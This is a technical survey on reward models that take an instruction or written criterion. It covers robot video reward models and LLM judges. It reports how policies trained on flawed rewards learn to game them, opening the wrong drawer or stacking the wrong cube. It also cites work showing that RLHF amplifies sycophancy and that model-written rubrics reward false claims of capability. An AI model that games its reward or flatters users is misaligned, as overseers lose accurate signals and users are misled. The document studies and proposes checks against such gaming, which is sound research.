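If models reward the wrong object because their training rarely penalised it, better negative examples should help. Huang and colleagues replace the instruction in 10% of their training examples with one from another recording and train the model to answer that the recording and instruction do not match. Since the replacement can come from any other recording, many of these mismatches are probably easy to spot. For robot policies, *CAST* (2025) pairs each observation with several instructions and the actions that would carry them out. Policies trained with these extra labels succeeded roughly twice as often as similar policies trained without them.

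Thiruvenkadam and colleagues use the term "counterfactual data" for failed attempts at the original instruction, not for changed instructions. Their four sources covered five tasks, including pouring from a cup and putting a spoon on a plate. They fine-tuned Robometer on each source and tested it on 250 attempts by two policies that had produced none of the training data.

| Source | Recordings per task | Effect of adding more on Robometer |
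|---|---|---|
| Operator guides the robot's arm | 5, including 4 failures | Largest gain with five recordings; no larger amount tested |
| Robot's own policy | About 20 | Ten matched the operator's five; twenty did worse than no extra training |
| Person acts by hand | 20, including 19 failures | Little change between five and twenty |
| Simulation of the real scene | 30, including 29 failures | Improved up to ten; worse than no extra training at 25 to 30 |

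With five recordings per task, all four sources helped Robometer rank attempts and detect success. Videos of people were the second most helpful source, ahead of the robot's own attempts, even though they show a hand instead of a robot arm. The decline with more data is harder to interpret because the researchers also trained the model for longer, so it may have overfitted.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave GPT-4o five scored recordings from each source and prompted it to estimate progress with GVL, the method that shuffles a video's frames. The examples barely changed its results, whichever source they came from. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might make better use of the examples.

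The extra data corrected some mistakes. In one failed attempt at pouring, the original Robometer's score rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved, while a person scored the attempt 0.4. In the cup-stacking task, its score was about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, apparently because some cups were already stacked. When the researchers used the rewards to train a real robot on three tasks, the average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions.

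However, these results don't show that the adapted models would do better on a hard instruction swap. Each task had one instruction, so a model could improve just by recognising poor execution. The simulated failures came from seven scripted errors, such as failing to grip, releasing too early or missing the target, and none of them made the robot pick up a different object.

The most relevant training data would show the same action with different objects, as *CriticHack* also concludes. For example, with the egg and the onion both on the table, the robot could move each in turn, and training could pair both videos with both instructions. The benchmark code from Hu and colleagues could generate many such pairs, but a model trained on them would need a different test, preferably with real objects and with actions other than picking up and placing.

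## Policies trained against a conditioned reward

A reward model that gives credit for the wrong object might still be good enough to train a robot, as long as the right object gets a little more. Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward with low average error can favour bad behaviour, but not that training will find that behaviour. In the most direct test so far, *CriticHack* trained policies on scores from Robometer and RoboReward-8B and used a simulator to record which object each policy moved.

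### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer, which starts partly open, opens more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the arm achieves very little. The simulator classifies attempts by the drawers' positions, but the reward models receive only the instruction and eight images of the attempt.

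The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a short series of arm movements remains. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In each training run, it then made 5,040 more attempts and received one reward at the end of each. The reward from Robometer was its estimated probability of success, and the reward from RoboReward-8B was its expected grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on true completion, which the simulator calculated as the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

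The table gives the average change in percentage points, measured on the same 512 starting conditions before and after training.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on a learned reward increased both success and wrong-object failures in every run. Training on true completion increased success at least as much, and its small change in wrong-object failures is within the margin of error. The starting policy, task and training algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

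The third row uses the recipe that Liang and colleagues published and recommend for training a robot with Robometer. It rewards the policy according to predicted progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. When they trained a real robot, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward-4B. They attributed the difference to RoboReward often giving full marks for unrelated tasks, such as picking up the wrong object. Robometer showed the same weakness in a related drawer experiment, where the 0.6 threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

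The rise in success overstates the improvement, because about half of Robometer's gain comes from attempts that open both drawers, which count as successes. Over eight runs per reward, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and 10.8 with true completion as the reward.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second starting policy that already had some training on both reward models. Training with Robometer again raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8). When attempts from the same starting conditions were compared across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly taught an arm that had been achieving little to open a drawer, often the wrong one.

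The effect carried over to a real Franka robot arm and a matching cabinet. The researchers ran the simulator-trained policies without further training, for 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies is unlikely to be chance, though its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

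### Why the usual checks pass

A developer would normally check that a reward model separates successes from failures before using it, and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks here. Its AUROC on the first starting policy's attempts is 0.850, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

That figure is a weighted average. AUROC compares a random success with a random failure, and the failure is either a wrong-object failure or one of the others, so

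AUROC = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N,

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, A_W is the AUROC of successes against those failures, and A_N is the AUROC against the rest. The starting policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those attempts, so λ is 0.17. With the measured values of A_W and A_N,

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer is close to guessing at telling the right drawer from the wrong one, but that comparison counts for only a sixth of the overall AUROC. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The results for the second starting policy and the policies trained from it came close to this, with an A_W of 0.372, worse than guessing, and an overall AUROC of 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts among nearly 21,000, 13 opened the wrong drawer. *RoboValue* (2026),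 a benchmark of simulated and real robots, similarly finds that models can separate good outcomes from bad ones and still miss the details of an instruction.

The second check passes because a success rate doesn't measure how the remaining attempts fail. The success rate rose under every reward in the table, and only a separate count of wrong-object failures showed that they had increased.

### Changing the drawer in the instruction

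Swapping the instruction can show whether Robometer uses the drawer's name at all. The researchers rescored the images from 3,584 attempts under different instructions. The attempts came from the first starting policy and six policies trained from it.

| Instruction | Average score, middle drawer opened | Average score, only upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
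| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer clearly uses part of the instruction, since the scores almost vanish when the instruction is about a cup. But when the instruction names the top drawer, the order of the two columns should reverse, and it doesn't. D from the previous section, which is positive when the correct pairs have the higher total score, is (0.679 − 0.747) − (0.619 − 0.602) = −0.085. Attempts that opened the middle drawer got their highest average score under "open the bottom drawer". Some of the attempts in the first column also opened the upper drawer, which complicates the comparison but could hardly explain why naming a different drawer raised their scores.

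RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", it gave an average grade of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that opened the top drawer.

The training data may be partly responsible. Robometer's mismatched instructions come from other recordings and often describe a quite different task. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues used a language model to plan the rewritten commands and told it not to switch to another instance of the same object in commands worth a grade of 3 or 4. They gave changing "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door" as an example of a forbidden switch. Neither procedure was designed to teach a reward model to tell one drawer from another.

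### Predicting what training will amplify

A standard formula from reinforcement learning predicts when an error like this will change a policy's behaviour. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that the policy π maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities of different trajectories τ have changed, and β sets the cost of changing them. To find the best policy, define

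π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_β is the best policy. For example, if one attempt scores 0.6 and another 0.2, then setting β = 0.2 multiplies the first attempt's probability relative to the second's by e² ≈ 7.4. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

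The probability of a type of outcome c, such as a wrong-object failure, follows by adding up the attempts of that type. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β],

where r̄_c is the average reward for that outcome under the starting policy and r̄ is the average over all its attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average. It doesn't have to score above success.

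On the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes score far above the average, so both should become more common. With β = 1, the approximation raises wrong-object failures from 14% to 18% and successes from 17% to 23%, while the other failures, which average only 0.18, become less common. The researchers also used the exact formula, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it did in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match isn't expected, because the formula can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also produce new behaviour.

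*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For 30 to 40% of the prompts tested, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correct ones. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The formula also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour. Opening the wrong drawer is therefore amplified little if the starting policy almost never does it, and a flaw in a reward model can range from harmless to serious depending on the policy.

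When β is small, the exponential makes the highest scores outweigh everything else. If wrong-object failures hold those top scores, they can replace successes. *CriticHack* produced this result with a simpler policy that only chooses among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a simulated assembly task, where a vision-language model's predicted reward rose throughout training but the robot never completed the task. A developer can at least tell from a falling or flat success rate that something is wrong.

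The simpler policies also allowed a broader test of the formula. Across 26 combinations of training run and task setting, the predicted and actual changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Three ways to arrange the cubes

The second task is to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube sits nearby. The decoy is either blue or a red very close to the target's. Here the starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so when it stacks the wrong cube, it does so in place of the right one. The prediction therefore depends on whether wrong or correct stacks score higher.

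Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions. Before training, the researchers made a prediction for each of three layouts based on the starting policy's attempts.

| Layout | Score, correct stacks | Score, wrong stacks | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
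| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | About 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the third layout, the near-red decoy still scored 0.67, but the blue one scored 0.17. The policy chooses positions in much the same way for both decoys, so it also learned to avoid near-red cubes from the low score for blue ones. Policies trained on the simulator's record of correct stacks made no wrong stacks in any layout by the end of training.

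The first two layouts have the same instruction and the same pair of cubes, but with their positions swapped. Position affected Robometer's scores more than the difference between the two reds did. In the second layout, success reached 88% and wrong stacks disappeared, so a developer who tested only that layout could wrongly conclude that Robometer had learned what "bright red" means. Its scores did distinguish red from blue, so it made partial use of the colour word, but whether that was enough depended on where the cubes were.

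### A check before training

Developers can use the same calculation as a test before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, while a single training run took 5,040.

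The test was right in all nine of the main simulated experiments, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It also works on real video. In the starting policy's trials on the Franka arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

However, the developer has to anticipate the failure. If nobody labels attempts that open the wrong drawer, they are counted with the other failures. The developer also has to work out which attempts compete with each other. In the second and third cube layouts, wrong stacks scored above the average of all attempts, so the comparison used for the drawers would have predicted an increase that didn't happen. The policy's habit of choosing by position made the right comparison clear here, but another policy might fall between the two patterns. The nine experiments also covered only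 two tasks.

The size of the score gap doesn't reliably predict how much failures increase either. Wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average with Robometer and 0.16 above it with RoboReward-8B, but they increased by about the same amount with both.

### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the check, training more gently does not solve the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures increased at every stage of Robometer training, so stopping early would have meant fewer of these failures but also less success. Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction makes the problem worse, because Robometer gives the middle drawer more credit when the instruction names a different drawer.

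A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with success labels from the simulator did work as a reward. The success rate of policies trained on its output rose by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not measurably improve the results.

The researchers prefer a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the eight images and sends them to Robometer. If the arm opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show it in its original position, and the attempt no longer looks like a success. The average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

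Training on the repaired reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion. In the cube layout where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

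Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawers because the starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair works around Robometer's weakness without correcting it. A person or a program has to specify for the simulator which objects the instruction names, which is the part of the instruction that Robometer failed to use. The method also requires a simulator that can restore every object, so it can't score attempts on a physical robot. The method would be wrong for an instruction such as "clear the table", which names none of the objects that have to move. It hides side effects too, since a robot that knocks over a glass on its way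 to the drawer gets the same score as one that doesn't.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the success rate of policies trained on it. The results above seem to conflict with this finding, but the success rate also rose in the drawer experiments. A policy can succeed more often and also open the wrong drawer more often if its other failures become less common.

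The kinds of error also differ. Lee and colleagues' three simulated tasks each involve handling a single object, and the earlier, less accurate versions of their reward model probably made more mistakes of every kind, many of which directly reduce success. Among their examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a grade of 5 when a drawer stayed closed and a grade of 2 when the robot had opened one. Mistakes like these weaken the reward for doing the task at all. But a robot that gets full marks for opening the neighbouring drawer still learns to grasp a handle and pull, which helps it open the right drawer too.

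Other studies support the link between reward accuracy and policy success, with similar limits. Liang and colleagues trained policies with three versions of Robometer on two simulated tasks, and the policies learned fastest with the version that had the best offline results. *Grana* (2026) compares four sources of reward on two real tasks, inserting a star-shaped part and moving a tube to a rack. On both tasks, sources with lower error led to equal or higher success. Neither study counted wrong-object failures separately.

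Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude from their real-robot experiments that offline measures only loosely predict the results of training, and their results show this even for success rates. Training on the original Robometer reduced success at stacking cups from 45% to 5%, even though the reward also included a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. Robometer gave about half credit before any cup had moved. For pouring, a version adapted with simulated failures gave scores close to the original model's in the example they examined, but training on it led to 60% success, compared with 35% for the original. With only 20 trials per condition, some of the difference in pouring could be chance, but the drop in cup stacking is too large for chance to explain.

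## Language-model reward models that read written criteria

Reward models for text have the same form as those for robots. The response y replaces the robot's behaviour, and the instruction has two parts: a prompt x, which is the user's request, and a criterion c, which states how to judge the response. The criterion may be a principle such as "prefer short answers", a description of the user, or a rubric (a list of requirements). If the reward r(y, x, c) follows the criterion, changing the criterion should be able to reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

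Some of these models are language models with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Others, often called LLM judges, write an assessment that ends in a score or verdict, so any general-purpose language model can serve as one. In both designs, one network processes the prompt, criterion and response as a single text. As with the video models, this lets the score depend on the criterion but doesn't guarantee that it will.

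### Replacing the prompt

Even the prompt can have little influence on a reward model's scores. In typical preference data, each pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so a model can fit the Bradley-Terry loss by learning which response looks better regardless of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in the training pairs of a strong reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, with other prompts from the same data. The differences in score between the two responses stayed centred on their original values. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores of solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot.

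Some of this is reasonable, because a clear and coherent answer is better than a garbled one under most prompts. Mao and colleagues therefore split the score difference between two responses, Δr(x), into a prompt-free part Δr₂ and a remainder that depends on the prompt. They choose Δr₂ so that the remainder favours neither response on average:

E[σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂)] = ½,

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the two responses. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and response A leads by 3 points under one and trails by 1 under the other. Then Δr₂ is 1, because σ(2) + σ(−2) = 1, and the prompt-dependent part is 2 under the first prompt and −2 under the second. If A led by 3 under both, the prompt-free part would be 3 and nothing would be left for the prompt to explain.

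During training, Mao and colleagues update the model first on pairs with a small prompt-free part and save the others for later. They report that this improves both the reward model's generalisation and the language models trained with it. The split measures how much the prompt affects the reward, but not whether the effect is correct, because nobody has labelled which response is better under the substituted prompts.

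### Preferences that reverse

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built data in which each prompt comes with two responses and two criteria, and the better response under one criterion is the worse one under the other. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the criterion is nutritional facts, and the second is better if the criterion is the effect on the food industry.

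A model that ignores the criterion ranks the two responses the same way under both criteria, so it is right once and wrong once. This is the text version of scoring two robot videos under both of their instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, more than 20,000 items arranged in such pairs. A second version replaces each criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, from which the model has to infer what matters. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

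| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 0.523 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Mistral RM 7B | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.502 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| Mistral CARM 7B | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary reward models, but they ranked about 87% of the pairs correctly when the criterion was part of their input. CARM is Mistral RM further trained on data that included other items from the same dataset, so it achieved its near-perfect result on new prompts but with a kind of criterion that was in its training data.

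The items are also fairly easy, because Pitis and colleagues preferred clear cases to ambiguous ones. A criterion about economics shares many words with an essay about economics, so a model could get many pairs right by matching words. On another dataset, where the context is a longer description of how an assistant should behave, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.640 and CARM scored 0.787.

Preference Bench, an older dataset with written criteria, shows why the reversal is needed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.854 on it without the criteria and 0.860 with them, so a high score on it is almost no evidence that a model uses the criteria.

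In a harder test, Pitis and colleagues added a criterion stating that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. Without this criterion, UltraRM agreed with people on 77% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers. Reversing every ranking would have lowered agreement to about 23%, but it fell only to 72%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, and CARM's from 77% to 52%. These models could use a criterion to choose between two good essays, but they had much more trouble overriding a strong general preference for good writing.

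More recent reward models still have trouble when the request itself sets the standard for a good response. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers. Three Skywork reward models each ranked 65% to 70% of pairs correctly.

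Users can also convey a criterion through examples. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes labelled comparisons as part of its input, and the more reversed examples it is given, the more it follows the reversed labels. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn 32 of a simulated user's comparisons into a written profile. With that profile, CARM predicted 76% of the user's other preferences, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the user's true profile.

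### Principles kept out of training

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a model specifically to follow written principles and tested it on new ones. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. For each pair of principle and prompt, several language models wrote responses. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of the four judges agreed on.

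RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. It takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, then writes out its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and makes the better ones more likely. An output's reward depends 85% on how well its scores and ranking match the agreed ones and 15% on its format. Large mistakes lower the reward more than small ones. If the agreed scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping A and B lowers the reward more than swapping B and C.

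The test set, RABench, has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Two people checked each ranking, and only those that both accepted remained.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX, the best conventional reward model tested | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

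The model in the last row never receives the principle but still gets two thirds of the pairs right, so more than half of RewardAnything's lead over guessing can be achieved without the principle. The responses came from ten models that were all instructed to follow the principle, and the stronger models probably wrote better responses regardless of which principle they were given. RABench therefore isolates the use of the principle less well than preference reversal does.

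The principle still raises accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model uses instructions it didn't train on. But the new principles came from the same hand-written set as the training principles, so they test new sentences more than new kinds of criteria. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also helped produce the correct answers, which probably raises their results.

The training method mattered as much as the data. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct evaluations instead of using GRPO, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below the untrained starting model's. They suggest that imitation led the model to memorise. Leaving out the written reasoning at test time reduced accuracy to 73.9%.

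A written principle can also counteract a known spurious correlate. The hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. Given a principle that puts accuracy above presentation, RewardAnything chose the correct answer 84.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with the same principle, so ten points of RewardAnything's result come from its training.

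### Reversing the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, got a much worse result by reversing existing criteria. They used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with clinician-written criteria. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, leaving the conversation and response unchanged. The judge decided whether the response satisfied each version. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of 1,000 pairs when Gemma had written the responses, and in 32.2% when Llama had.

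The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. A judge can also be correct to give the same verdict on a criterion and its reversal. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend a daily dose of 10 mg, and the reversed version requires it to advise against the drug. A response that never mentions the drug fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend a daily dose of 10 mg", guarantees that the verdict should change. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewrites reversed the intended meaning, but a rewrite can pass that check without being a strict negation.

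The detailed results suggest that this matters:

| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One satisfied, one violated | 168 | 322 |
| Both violated | 824 | 646 |
| Both satisfied | 8 | 31 |

Most of the unchanged verdicts were "violated" both times, which could often be right, so the figures of 16.8% and 32.2% probably exaggerate the judge's errors. "Satisfied" both times is always wrong if the criteria are opposites. This happened in only 1% to 3% of pairs, but the judge rarely returned "satisfied" at all. If its verdicts on the two versions had been statistically unrelated, it would have returned "satisfied" for both in about 7 of Gemma's pairs and 29 of Llama's, almost exactly as often as it did. The judge therefore treated the two versions much like separate criteria that were both hard to meet, and there is no sign that it detected the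 opposition between them.

In a related experiment, Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate the same criterion. The judge correctly told them apart in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but this result doesn't depend on whether a criterion has an exact opposite, and it also suggests that the judge is weak.

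Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable in this way, because a criterion that demands an exact dose is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. As with the term h(g) earlier, a tendency to give low scores under one criterion doesn't affect which of two responses ranks higher.

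A flip rate should be reported with a measure of stability, because a judge that decided by tossing a coin would change its verdict in half of the pairs, far more often than Qwen did. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's response to meaningful changes is independent of its stability under irrelevant ones, and that the response cannot be interpreted without also knowing the stability.

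Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, which tests seven judges, all but one of them newer than Qwen2.5. They keep the meaning of the rubric but reverse its numbering, so that excellent is 1 instead of 5. They then convert the scores back and compare them with the original scores. As a baseline, they compare two runs that both use the original numbering. On a set of summaries, GPT-4o mini's scores matched 90% of the time between the two original runs, but only 65% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

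GPT-5.4 was much less affected than GPT-4o mini on this task, although its agreement fell from 74% to 59% on a ten-point scale. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more affected than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks, so larger models were not always better. The test is also narrower than Bagaria and colleagues' test, because a judge may assess the response correctly and then write a high number out of habit. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment of reversing the criteria themselves with a strong judge, which would be the direct way to settle the question.

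### Choosing the criterion and applying it

When nobody supplies a criterion, the model has to work one out from the prompt, which adds another source of error. Pitis and colleagues separate the two. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two responses under the intended criterion c. Let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate under that criterion, and Δ̂_ĉ its estimate under the criterion ĉ that it guessed. Then

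|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right-hand side is the error in applying the correct criterion, and the second is the effect of guessing the wrong one. If the true difference is 2 and the model estimates it as 1.5 under the correct criterion but −1 under its guess, the terms are 0.5 and 2.5. The model scores the wrong response higher even though it can apply the correct criterion fairly well.

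DeepSeek researchers found early evidence that choosing principles is the harder part (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). They compared judges given no principles, judges that wrote their own, and judges given filtered principles from GPT-4o. The table gives their accuracy on difficult chat questions and on IFEval, which tests explicit requirements such as a word limit.

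| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chat | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, chat | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases, while filtered ones helped in all four. But the filter kept principles that had led to the correct answer, which a judge wouldn't know in practice. Even with this advantage, the gain was under two points in three of the cases.

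Liu and colleagues responded by training a model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. Given the prompt and the responses, it writes principles and a critique, and scores each response from 1 to 10. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if it scores the best response highest and −1 otherwise. The criterion is therefore part of the model's output instead of an input that a person controls. Since the model receives the responses before it writes the principles, it could also write principles that justify a preference it already has.

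*RubricBench* avoids this problem by having experts write rubrics from the prompt alone. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses and gave each prompt a list of 2 to 10 yes-or-no requirements. They then changed only the source of the rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
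| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The low scores without a rubric are partly due to the choice of pairs, since the researchers favoured ones where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Even so, the gain from human rubrics is too large to come from judges that ignore their criteria. For the three newer judges, this gain is 22 to 28 points larger than the gain from rubrics they wrote themselves, so their greater general capability did not make them good at choosing what to look for.

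In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles all cases. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit that this isn't feasible and to define a smaller task, so the honest response wins. The model-written rubric instead requires particular programming tools that the user never mentioned, and a response that falsely claims to handle everything wins. Across five methods, between 54% and 76% of the requirements that models wrote matched nothing in the human rubric. Writing more rubrics didn't improve accuracy, which for GPT-4o mini went from 48.0% with 4 rubrics per prompt to 46.8% with 32.

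Errors in applying the criteria account for part of what remains. In one example, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge marked response B as failing this requirement but still chose it because its explanation was better. In other cases, both responses met every requirement, and the judge chose between them using a consideration that wasn't in the rubric.

### Three measures that can disagree

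Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured their reward model, ReVeR, on fidelity to the criterion, accuracy on human preferences and usefulness for training. They found that one of these can improve while another gets worse.

ReVeR writes a rubric from the prompt alone and scores each response separately. The rubric contains hard rules, which a response either satisfies or breaks, and principles, which it satisfies to some degree. The total is

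S = Σ sᵢ + (1 / (101·|P|)) Σ pⱼ,

where each sᵢ is 0 or 1 for a hard rule, each pⱼ is a score from 0 to 100 for a principle, and |P| is the number of principles. A response that satisfies two hard rules and scores 60 on the only principle gets 2.59. One that satisfies a single rule can get at most 1.99, however good it is otherwise.

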